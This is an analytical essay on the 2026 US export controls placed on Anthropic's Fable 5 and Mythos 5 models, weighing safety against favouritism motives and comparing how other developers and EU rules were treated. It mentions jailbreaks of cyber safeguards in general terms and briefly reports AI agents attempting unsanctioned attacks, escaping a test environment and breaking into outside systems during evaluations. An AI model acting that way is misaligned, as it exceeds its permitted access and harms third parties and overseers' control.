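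The two government institutes can publish comparisons between developers. In July they released a joint assessment of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model. In its summary, AISI wrote that the model trailed the leading proprietary American models. A similar test of the claims in the June dispute would give several developers' models the same tasks, using software flaws that no model could have seen in training. Testers would run each model with its safeguards on and, where the developer allowed it, with them off. They would put the same effort into bypassing each set of safeguards. They would also repeat every trial, because a model can answer the same request differently each time. Graders should not know which model produced each result. The institutes could then publish the scores and send any working jailbreaks privately to the developers.

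If Fable 5 alone produced serious attacks once its safeguards had failed, the danger would be real under both standards. If GPT-5.5 and other models produced such attacks equally well, Anthropic would be right about added risk, and the government would have to defend an absolute standard that also covered those models. Fable 5 might instead have been both the most dangerous model without safeguards and the hardest to jailbreak. Officials would then have to weigh the greater harm a jailbreak could cause against its lower likelihood.

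The design of such a test can affect its result. AISI reported that Anthropic and OpenAI models had attempted unsanctioned attacks during its cyber evaluations, but cautioned that its own design choices had encouraged the behaviour, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*. Testers may also lack access to a model. Anthropic did not give AISI its next Claude model before release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, so the institute could no longer find flaws in time for them to be fixed before launch.

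Even a perfect test run now would show only how dangerous the model was. To judge officials' motives, we would also need to know what information they had on 12 June. A CAISI or NSA result dated before the letter would be much better evidence of sincere alarm than one the government obtained afterwards.

### Whether the controls fit the danger

A jailbreak works for anyone who knows it, including American criminals. Barring foreign nationals would therefore have removed only some of the potential attackers, and Axios reported that Anthropic was already blocking foreign adversaries. The order also covered users in allied countries and some of Anthropic's own staff, who might have helped with a fix.

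Officials could answer that the order's practical effect mattered, not its wording. They had asked Anthropic to fix the model or withdraw it, and Anthropic could obey the order only by shutting the models down, which achieved the withdrawal. Congress had not passed a law for approving or recalling frontier models, so officials who wanted quick results had to use powers designed for something else. We would therefore expect the order to fit the jailbreak poorly even if the officials were sincerely worried.

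But the jailbreak does not explain why the letter covered Mythos 5, which already lacked the safeguards in question and was available only to trusted partners. A nationality-based restriction on both models makes more sense if officials were worried about foreign access. Albergotti reported such a worry at the time, citing one source. The White House later told Axios that it had threatened export controls a couple of weeks before the June letter, after learning that an organisation with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos.

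Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, add that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos and that Anthropic later added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. Other outlets identified it as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic had promptly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. The NSA was reportedly pressing for emergency controls even before Fable 5 came out.

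If these reports are right, Amazon's call may have provided an opportunity to impose controls that part of the government already wanted. The motive would still be safety, but Sacks's account would be incomplete, and Anthropic's tests of the jailbreak would have addressed only part of the government's case.

Narrower measures were available for either danger. Anthropic could have responded to the jailbreak by sending more security questions to Opus 4.8, as it already did with blocked requests, while it improved the filter. Officials could have dealt with foreign access by requiring approval for each new Mythos partner. Sources told Axios that the government had hastily used a "blunt instrument" where it needed a more precise one, and they blamed the speed of the technology and a clash of personalities. Officials say they tried something milder first and used the export controls as a last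 resort. Whether that is true depends largely on what was said in the disputed phone calls.

### What changed before the controls ended

The administration lifted the controls, as Sacks had said it would, after Anthropic trained a classifier to block the technique and CAISI tested it. This favours the safety explanation, because officials who mainly wanted to hurt the company would have had less reason to accept a technical fix.

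Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without making the model worse for defenders. Anthropic's patch, a new classifier, blocked the technique almost every time, but the company acknowledged that it also flags harmless coding requests more often. Blocking one technique also doesn't prevent people from finding another. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials had demanded guardrails that no one could bypass, which many experts consider impossible at present. The government eventually accepted much less. Officials may have learned more about the technology by then, or they may never have held firmly to the original demand.

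Anthropic also made other concessions alongside the classifier. It promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. These would have satisfied a government that wanted leverage over the company, so the end of the controls does not clearly show whether the government was acting on that motive or on concern about the flaw. When Lutnick announced the decision, he said that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, but his statement, as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, includes no test result or threshold.

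Fable 5 came back with the same underlying model, which is hard to reconcile with a strict absolute standard, under which the model's abilities would have been reason enough to keep it off the market. By 30 June the government was evidently willing to accept those abilities with better safeguards. Meanwhile, Anthropic, Amazon and other companies were drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It scores how much a jailbreak adds to what a user can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. The first criterion is the added-risk standard, and by Anthropic's tests the Amazon technique would score low on it.

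### Real dangers and selective motives

A real flaw in Fable 5 does not rule out favouritism. If every car on a road is speeding and a police officer stops only the one driven by a personal enemy, the driver would not have got a ticket without speeding, but the speeding does not explain why the officer chose that car.

As an invented example, if the chance of finding a serious flaw behind the restriction is 0.9 when the motive is safety and 0.6 when it is favouritism, the likelihood ratio is 1.5. Confirming the danger should then make an observer only slightly more confident that the motive was safety. It would be stronger evidence if the test also showed that no rival's model had a comparable flaw, because officials who cared only about safety would then have had no other developer to restrict.

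A weak technical case is similarly ambiguous. Only about a day passed between Amazon's call and Lutnick's letter, which left little time to try to reproduce the findings on other companies' models. Anthropic told officials that other models could do the same things, but according to IAPP's summary of Politico's account, the officials were "unmoved" because they felt they already had "proof". Officials in a hurry might reasonably distrust such a claim from the company they were about to restrict, and hostile officials would have ignored it anyway.

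Officials' actions once they had more time are better evidence. Herrera and Nolan report that Anthropic's engineers reached Washington that weekend, but that the talks had ended in an impasse by Tuesday 16 June. The controls on Fable 5 lasted another two weeks. If haste had been the only problem, officials might have relaxed the controls as soon as they could confirm that weaker models gave the same results. Those results would have given them no reason to do so if they were applying an absolute standard, or if their main worry was who had access to Mythos.

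## Published criteria and stated reasons

The Commerce Department had not published a danger threshold before June, so outsiders could not check whether Fable 5 crossed one or whether other models did too. They had to judge the decision from what officials wrote in the letter and said afterwards.

### Why a rule written in advance is evidence

A rule that officials set before a case arises limits their choice of target. An official with a grudge can use it only against a company that meets its conditions, and must then explain why the government spared other companies that also meet them. Outsiders can check how officials applied the rule, provided they can measure what it refers to.

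A danger threshold is stronger evidence of a safety motive if officials wrote it before choosing which company to restrict. Suppose a government restricts one of five leading developers, and only one of the five has a model above a threshold that officials wrote a year earlier. If the motive is safety, the restricted developer is almost certain to be that one. If officials picked a company they disliked for reasons unrelated to its technology, the chance is one in five. Learning that the restricted developer's model is above the threshold therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 5 in favour of safety. But if officials wrote the threshold after choosing the company, they could have set it to cover that company's model, and the ratio falls to about 1.

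Stated reasons are the same kind of evidence as published criteria, but weaker. When an official names a specific danger, others can test the claim, and every company whose product poses that danger has reason to expect the same treatment.

### The reasons in the June letter

Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tell a company it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

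Lutnick did give a formal reason in the letter, writing that officials feared such users could deploy the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not give the facts behind this fear or, as Harvard Law Review points out, explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible. He also set no end date. The licence requirement would last until BIS sent another letter, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

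This formal reason is weak evidence of motive, because officials must make such a finding whenever they use section 744.22(b). Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported abilities gave the finding some factual basis. But the regulation concerns particular countries, and the firm calls its use against every foreign person unprecedented.

Kessler gave Congress a fuller account in July. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that CAISI handled assessments for the department. S&P Global's report of the hearing gives no date for an assessment and no list of models tested. Officials could release both to show whether CAISI had finished an assessment before the letter, without revealing how any attack works.

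Lutnick kept to the language of export law when he relaxed the controls. Axios reported that in his letter of 26 June he credited Anthropic with "significant progress" and said the department had evaluated "diversion risks", the risks that the models would reach people who should not have them. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reported that he withdrew the controls on 30 June because of BIS's view of the risks "now presented" by the models. He did not say how much risk was acceptable or what had reduced the risk.

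The new classifier may be part of the answer, since it limited what a foreign intelligence service could get out of Fable 5. But it did not change who could use Mythos 5, and Lutnick lifted the restrictions on both models the same evening. Anthropic said it was coordinating with the government on which further partners would get Mythos 5, so an informal understanding may have addressed that concern.

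### Remote access as an export

Fable 5 users send text to a remote server and receive text back, but they never obtain the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS told companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export if it transferred no technology or source code. Those opinions were still on BIS's website in June, according to Mayer Brown. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought BIS lacked it.

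The department had also never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 covered only model weights, and the Trump administration abandoned it that May, saying it would have stifled innovation.

The government could reply that access is sometimes enough to copy a model. In distillation, a rival asks a model a vast number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review doubts that this argument would succeed. The regulations do not treat giving a foreign national a program's object code, the form a computer runs, as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

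Officials who abandon their own published position to act against one company invite suspicion, though haste and the lack of a recall law could also explain the departure. BIS's next cases should be better evidence. The June letter will look like a change of policy if BIS applies the new reading to other developers' remote services, and more like an exception made for Anthropic if it quietly returns to the old opinions.

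On 18 June, four members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) reminded Lutnick that Congress, in section 4817(b)(2), requires an interagency process and public notice before the department identifies an emerging technology for control. They asked whether he had followed this procedure and, if not, what allowed him to bypass it. Kessler's reported answer in July was that is-informed letters in general did not need interagency review. He did not address the public notice.

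### What public guidance could settle

Just Security argued that the Commerce Department could "end speculation about its motivations" with public guidance on the threat, the steps that would remove it, and the likelihood that other models had similar weaknesses. If the department had published those steps, observers could have checked whether officials lifted the controls when Anthropic completed them or when it made unrelated concessions. A statement about other models would have been even more valuable, because it would have committed the department to a position on Anthropic's rivals.

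Guidance written after 12 June would not have ended the speculation immediately, because officials could have drafted it to justify what they had already done. It would have become better evidence each time the department applied it to another developer. Just Security also conceded that private one-off orders may be the only tool Commerce has unless the government accepts broader safety regulation of AI.

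Mayer Brown suggested a middle course. Once BIS knew which technical features worried it, it could publish a control under 0Y521, the department's holding category for new items that it wants to control before settling on a permanent classification number. Every developer could then see what was controlled. BIS did something similar in January 2020, when it published a technical description of software for training neural networks to analyse satellite and aerial images and required a licence for every country except Canada, effective immediately. A published control on AI software can therefore apply almost worldwide and take effect quickly, although officials probably needed more than a day to write that one.

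### The executive order on voluntary testing

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, a week before Fable 5 came out. The order provides for a classified process to measure models' cyber capabilities and a classified threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models are covered, after consulting other officials, according to the think tank IAPS.

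Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) explains that agencies had until 1 August to design a voluntary framework for dealing with developers before release. Under this framework, the government could examine a covered model for up to 30 days. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says the period was reportedly 90 days until companies lobbied against it.

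The framework did not exist on 12 June, so Anthropic could not have broken its rules and officials could not have used it to deal with the jailbreak.

The order also states that nothing in the relevant section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the government's later actions a stark contradiction of this promise. The legal conflict is less clear, because the clause limits only what officials can do under that section, and Lutnick used a separate export statute. In practice, the export powers and the order's voluntary process have become linked. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution if they did not follow the order's pathway, which gives developers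 who hear this good reason to treat the process as compulsory.

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials went through the final version with companies the next day but did not let them scan or photograph it, so the companies had to rely largely on memory. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It remained unpublished on 13 October, when Conner listed what outsiders did not know about it in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...* (2026).

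Most of what they do know comes from leaks. According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition. In Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), one source says the government was in effect telling developers "you know what I mean". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the government also has not published criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who get models early.

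Officials also told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI and AISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July, so the pause cannot have blocked all reports for the whole summer.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union regulates the same kind of model under a public law. Article 51 of its AI Act applies extra duties to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", mainly those at least as capable as the most advanced models. That definition is nearly as vague as "state of the art", so legislators added a numerical threshold. The European Commission presumes that a model qualifies if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic) to train it. The developer must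 notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, but can argue that its model is an exception.

The Commission may designate other models based on criteria in an annex to the Act. These criteria include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, benchmark results, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and its reach. The Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

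The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, it must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear the reply. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

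For other measures, the Act applies the safeguards of an older product safety regulation. The authority must state its exact grounds and normally give the company at least ten working days to respond. In an emergency it can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the decision.

Under this emergency rule, European officials who received Amazon's report in the June case might also have acted within a day, but they would have had to tell Anthropic exactly why. Urgency can explain why Lutnick did not consult the company properly before he wrote, but it is a much weaker explanation for why his letter contained no facts, or why the department had published none by the time it lifted the controls eighteen days later.

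| | June letter | Framework under the US order | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What brings a model under control | An official finding of diversion risk | A classified threshold and reportedly undefined terms | Training compute above 10²⁵ operations, or designation under listed criteria |
| Can a developer tell beforehand? | No | Only if officials share the threshold | Usually, from its own training records |
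| Reasons the company receives | A legal finding without the facts | Unpublished | Exact grounds |
| Chance to reply | Disputed talks beforehand, negotiation afterwards | Unpublished | Normally beforehand, or soon afterwards in an emergency |

The comparison makes the EU look somewhat better than it should. The Act leaves national security to the member states, so a European government that suspected foreign spies of using a model could also act in secret under its own laws. And the Commission can still choose which of the companies above the threshold to investigate first, so a public rule limits the possible targets but doesn't prevent an enforcer from favouring some of them.

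### Rules that fit one company, or any company

Officials can also write a rule that sounds general but catches only one company. The administration official who spoke to Axios in June described a threshold set by Mythos, which no rival had yet reached. That threshold could be a disguised way of naming Anthropic. It could equally be sensible, since regulators would naturally start with the most dangerous model they know of. One way to tell is to ask whether an independent expert could defend the threshold without mentioning the company. Another is to see whether the government moves the threshold when a company it likes reaches it.

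Enough time has passed to apply that second test to the EU's compute threshold. When negotiators agreed on it in late 2023, it probably covered only one or two models, all American, and a suspicious observer could have called it protectionism. Training runs have since grown much larger, and by outside estimates the same threshold now covers models from many developers, including the French company Mistral.

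Exemptions need the same scrutiny. The American framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. This is odd on safety grounds, because a developer cannot recall an open model after release, which makes a check beforehand more important. But the exemption does not single out Anthropic, since OpenAI's and Google's leading models are also closed. Officials may have wanted to encourage American open models, or may not yet have worked out how to review them. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP: Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that officials told companies on 4 August they were considering extending the framework to open models.

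Vague criteria cause the opposite problem. If officials can call almost any advanced model a national security risk, they can restrict a company they dislike, spare one they like, and follow the rule in both cases. Their compliance is then almost no evidence of their motive. The EU's annex has a milder form of this weakness because it lists criteria without specifying their weights, though the Commission must at least explain the result.

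### Secrecy and its reasons

Secrecy can protect the public. A description of a working jailbreak would help attackers. If developers know the exact test questions, they can train a model to do well on them, or to do badly if a low score means less regulation. A published threshold might encourage a company to stop just below it.

These arguments support classifying the benchmarks and perhaps the threshold, as the order does. They do not cover the framework, which the order does not classify. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", which states a preference more than a security reason. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that officials could withhold the details that would help an attacker and still publish their definition of a covered model. It adds that secrecy can make people suspect cronyism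 behind an approval as easily as a grudge behind a refusal.

On 9 September a coalition of 28 organisations, including the Center for American Progress and the conservative group Americans for Prosperity, made a similar request. In a letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they accepted that some parts might have to stay secret, but warned that a framework known only to the largest companies could lead to regulatory capture. Smaller laboratories have also complained, judging by the title of Nolan (2026), *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. If they are right, the secrecy favours the established firms as a group, including Anthropic.

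The government may have little to hide. A Semafor column compared the state of AI testing to the early days of aviation and suggested that the government had not yet worked out its methods. The vague definitions in the leaks fit this explanation well. Cautious or unprepared officials are therefore about as likely to be secretive as officials who want to avoid constraints, so secrecy is only weak evidence of favouritism. The Center for American Progress, a strong critic, allowed that the action against Mythos "may have been legitimate" and that another administration might have done the same.

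### Showing the reasons to people with clearances

The government can give its reasons to a limited audience without publishing them. The House members offered Lutnick a classified roundtable. In August, five members of the U.S. Senate (2026) asked for an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary, on how the administration would treat developers with comparable capabilities consistently and how a company could submit technical evidence and appeal. A judge can also read classified evidence in private, although Congress has limited court review of export controls.

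Such readers could settle several disputed facts without publishing a secret: whether an evaluation existed on 12 June, whether it covered other companies' models, and whether officials had discussed Chinese access before Amazon called. The public would then get a short answer from someone with less to gain than the department.

That answer would still have weaknesses. Judges tend to defer to the executive on predictions about national security, and committee members may divide along party lines. The company may also be unable to correct a technical mistake in evidence it cannot see. This mattered a great deal in June, because the main technical dispute was about what other models could do, and Anthropic had test results on that question. Engineers with security clearances could have argued the point in a closed hearing.

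Cleared readers would be most useful before a dispute. If the NSA deposited its threshold with a congressional committee today, officials could not secretly change it later to catch a particular company, even if the public never saw it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess models under the classified standard, while a civilian agency publishes the criteria for trusted partners. These centres take no money from AI developers, but many, including Lincoln Laboratory, depend on the Pentagon, which has been fighting Anthropic in court since March. They could therefore resist pressure from a company more easily than pressure from the government.

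## How similar developers were treated

With a published threshold, outsiders could have identified which other developers the government should have restricted along with Anthropic. Without one, they have to choose which companies to compare, and that choice can determine whether they conclude that similar developers were treated alike.

### Choosing a fair comparison

Lawyers call a similar company used for comparison a **comparator**. An analyst begins with the danger that officials gave as their reason and lists every developer whose models posed it, judging by both capabilities and safeguards. The analyst should write this list before looking up how the government treated anyone, because an analyst who wants a particular answer can always find some difference between a spared company and a restricted one. The analyst then compares what the government did to each company, when it acted,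 how much the action cost the company, and what the company had to do to end it.

Unequal treatment is evidence of favouritism only if neither the danger nor the company's response to it accounts for the difference.

For the June export controls, the obvious developers to compare are OpenAI, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI (called SpaceXAI by July). The Commerce Department already had a way to examine most of their models. In May it announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

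### OpenAI's GPT-5.6

In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. This explanation is more credible because an official had described the same threshold two weeks earlier, which committed the government to it before OpenAI's launch.

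OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June to about 20 companies. It had been showing the model to officials for a month and thought it might have to stagger the release, but it had not expected to need government approval for each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The limit also covered two smaller, cheaper versions. The Information reported that chief executive Sam Altman told staff that agreeing to the limit was the best way to get a wide release as soon as possible. CAISI then ran more tests while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions, and OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July.

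OpenAI got milder treatment than Anthropic, although the flaws found in GPT-5.6's safeguards sound worse. According to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*, AISI found universal jailbreaks for the model's cyber capabilities "within hours" during testing before release, whereas Anthropic described a single narrow jailbreak in Fable 5. However, AISI found the GPT-5.6 flaws before the public could use the model, and OpenAI says it dealt with them before the wide release, while Amazon's researchers found the Fable 5 jailbreak in a product already on sale. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) also reported, in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, that OpenAI's model appeared to lag slightly behind Mythos 5.

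### Whether a request and an order are equal treatment

The government kept both companies' models from the public for roughly similar periods: 18 days for Anthropic, from Lutnick's letter to the end of the controls, and 13 days for OpenAI, from GPT-5.6's limited launch to its public release. But OpenAI had to postpone a launch, whereas Anthropic had to withdraw products that customers were already using, under threat of criminal penalties and, by its own account, with 90 minutes' notice.

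The White House denies that it restricted OpenAI. When Axios reported that the administration had given GPT-5.6 a green light, an official replied, "No such permission is required or granted." If that is true, OpenAI could have refused and Anthropic could not, so the two companies were treated unequally. The Center for American Progress argues that OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic and agreed under an implicit threat. That would make the treatment more equal but the White House's description misleading. The government can hardly cite OpenAI as evidence of equal treatment while saying that OpenAI was free to refuse.

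A better defence is that officials apply the same policy to every company, asking first and issuing an order only if the company refuses. They say Anthropic refused. In July, Kessler warned that the Commerce Department had "tools" for companies that avoided the voluntary process, which suggests that OpenAI would also have faced an order if it had refused.

This defence depends on whether the two requests were comparable. OpenAI had weeks of discussion, while Anthropic says it got a short call with no technical detail. Officials can answer that they had no time for weeks of discussion once a flawed model was public. But the US government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. If Axios is right that OpenAI's case was the first of its kind, nobody had asked Anthropic to hold the model back. Either the jailbreak changed officials' minds, or they had missed a danger they could have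 raised earlier.

The GPT-5.6 restrictions are therefore fairly good evidence that the government would have acted on another developer's model of this class, but much weaker evidence that it would have taken the same action.

### Google, xAI and Meta

Google said on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Forlini mentions no restriction on the model.

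SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 on 8 July, while OpenAI was still waiting to release its own model widely. Customers outside the EU could use Grok 4.5 the same day. According to Axios, SpaceXAI said the model beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on several benchmarks but did not claim it beat competitors' largest and newest models. Meta introduced Muse Spark 1.1 the same week. The Center for AI Safety judged that neither model was generally as capable as the leading ones, though both seemed only months behind.

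| Developer and model | General capability | Known US action | Timing | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Among the leaders | Licence requirement with criminal penalties | Three days after launch | New classifier and other commitments |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 | Among the leaders | Request to serve only approved partners | Before launch | Further government tests |
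| Google, 3.5 Flash Cyber | No comparison available | Early access for the government | Before launch | No restriction reported |
| SpaceXAI, Grok 4.5 | Somewhat behind | No restriction reported | | |
| Meta, Muse Spark 1.1 | Somewhat behind | No restriction reported | | |

If the danger comes from models as capable as Mythos, then Grok 4.5 and Muse Spark 1.1 were not comparable, and the government was consistent in leaving them alone. Its consistency is less clear by Anthropic's measure, because Opus 4.8 could find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, and a model that really matched Opus 4.8 might have found them too. But SpaceXAI's benchmarks mostly covered engineering and office work, and testing Grok on Amazon's tasks would give better evidence than inferring from those scores.

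Musk said he expected to overtake the leaders soon. If SpaceXAI released a model that matched Mythos to the public without any request or review, that would be strong evidence of favouritism.

The dispute over Grok's sexualised images is a poor comparison with the June controls. *The Trump Administration's Grok Dilemma* (Branch, 2026) reports that French authorities searched the Paris offices of X, Musk's social network, on 3 February, while Washington largely stood aside. Despite that limit, the episode suggests that US officials had no general urge to restrict AI products, even after seeing Musk's company cause public harm.

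The known record may also be incomplete. Because is-informed letters are private, a rival could have received one without outsiders finding out.

### Approval of partner lists

The government launched Gold Eagle in July as a clearinghouse where companies and agencies use AI to find and fix software vulnerabilities. The Treasury Department runs it with support from the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

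CNBC then reported that the programme also covered the developers' early-access partners. Anthropic gave selected partners early access to its cyber models through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar programme called Daybreak. According to CNBC's sources, both partner lists now needed government approval (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*). The White House said participation was voluntary. Quartz (2026) described a central body that would decide which partners could join, but it was summarising the CNBC report, so the two articles count as one piece of evidence.

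If CNBC was right, this is the most equal treatment in the American record, because the same programme controlled the same decision for both companies. A grudge against Anthropic alone would be less likely to lead to equal treatment.

Officials could apply the same approval rule to every developer and still treat them unequally, for example by clearing OpenAI's partners in two days and leaving Anthropic's waiting for a month. To check, outsiders would need to know how many partners each company proposed, how many of them officials approved, how long the decisions took and why officials refused the rest. The government could publish most of this without naming a partner. Comparing developers would still not reveal favouritism among customers. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of officials granting early access to the Republican National Committee but not the Democratic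 National Committee before an election.

### When the first developer has no equal

A defender of the government can object that comparing the treatment of similar developers is unfair to any regulator facing a new danger, because there is no one to compare with the first developer to reach a dangerous capability.

The usual way to check the motive for restricting one developer is to see how the government treats the next, but the two cases are never identical. OpenAI reached roughly the same level within weeks, and the government restricted its model too. By late June, however, OpenAI knew that refusing could have serious consequences, and officials had learned that holding back a model before launch was easier than recalling one afterwards. Officials also knew that people were watching for a double standard. Each of these could have made the second restriction milder or more likely, whatever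 the motive for the first.

Comparing how the government treated different Anthropic models avoids some of these problems. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners in April, when its dispute with the Pentagon was already in court, and the Commerce Department imposed no export controls on that model. Officials who only wanted to hurt Anthropic could have imposed controls then, so the lack of controls favours the safety explanation. This evidence is weaker because the White House had reportedly been threatening controls before Fable 5 came out.

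BIS's wider record offers a looser comparison. By July, it had not added anyone to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to figures from the Center for Strategic and International Studies that S&P Global cites. Yet it acted against Anthropic, an American developer, within a day. However, diplomacy with China may have delayed the blacklist decisions, and that reason for delay would not have applied to Anthropic.

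Later releases should give a fairer test. If Anthropic and OpenAI each submit new models under the August framework and somebody publishes the results, observers can compare how long the reviews last and what officials demand.

### DeepSeek and the Pentagon's other suppliers

The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic should be compared with its treatment of a different set of developers, because the stated danger was sabotage by an adversary. Axios' *The U.S. government is treating DeepSeek better than Anthropic* pointed out that the Pentagon had not designated DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that stores user data in China under Chinese law. If officials were worried about foreign adversaries, it seems odd to designate a San Francisco company before DeepSeek.

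DeepSeek is a weaker comparison than it looks, though. The Navy and the Pentagon had already banned its use, while the military relied heavily on Claude. Officials therefore had more to fear from sabotage of Claude and less need for a new measure against DeepSeek. DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights, so someone who runs a copy on their own computers does not depend on what the company does later.

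But the ban covered only the military's own use. Axios explains that a supply chain risk designation also forces companies that work for the government to cut ties with the supplier. The Pentagon therefore pressed its contractors to drop Claude without putting the same pressure on them to drop DeepSeek. The difference in how much the Pentagon relied on the two products doesn't explain this very well.

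American suppliers are a closer comparison. The Pentagon made deals with other frontier developers after its talks with Anthropic broke down, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). If any of those developers kept limits like Anthropic's on surveillance and autonomous weapons, the limits alone cannot explain the designation. If they all agreed to allow any lawful use, they differed from Anthropic on the point in dispute, and their better treatment fits the Pentagon's account.

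A national security directive of 5 June requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology, according to Chatham House. The directive applies the Pentagon's demand to every developer. Officials wrote it after the dispute began, so it is weak evidence of why they designated Anthropic. It will become more useful when another developer insists on a limit and agencies have to decide how to respond.

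### Europe's inquiries into two companies

The European Commission is also looking at Anthropic, but over different events. During the summer, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests.

In August, the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). It sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the hacking incidents after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were not enough, according to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of both companies could open that month or in January. A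 spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

This sequence fits a safety motive well, because the Commission asked many companies for information and then concentrated on two that had disclosed serious incidents. But Meta had also disclosed one, in which its Muse Spark 1.1 broke into another company's systems during a test. The contractor responsible for the faulty test setup said the cause was the same type of error as in Anthropic's case, Nolan reported. The reports of planned investigations name only OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta may have given better answers, or the Commission may have cared more about three breached organisations than about one. If it opens the two investigations, it should be able to explain why it left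 Meta out.

The European inquiries cover two rivals, which makes a grudge against either of them a less likely explanation. The inquiries could still stem from a wish to help a third company, or from hostility to American developers in general. They do not help to explain Lutnick's letter, because they concern later incidents and reflect another government's motives.

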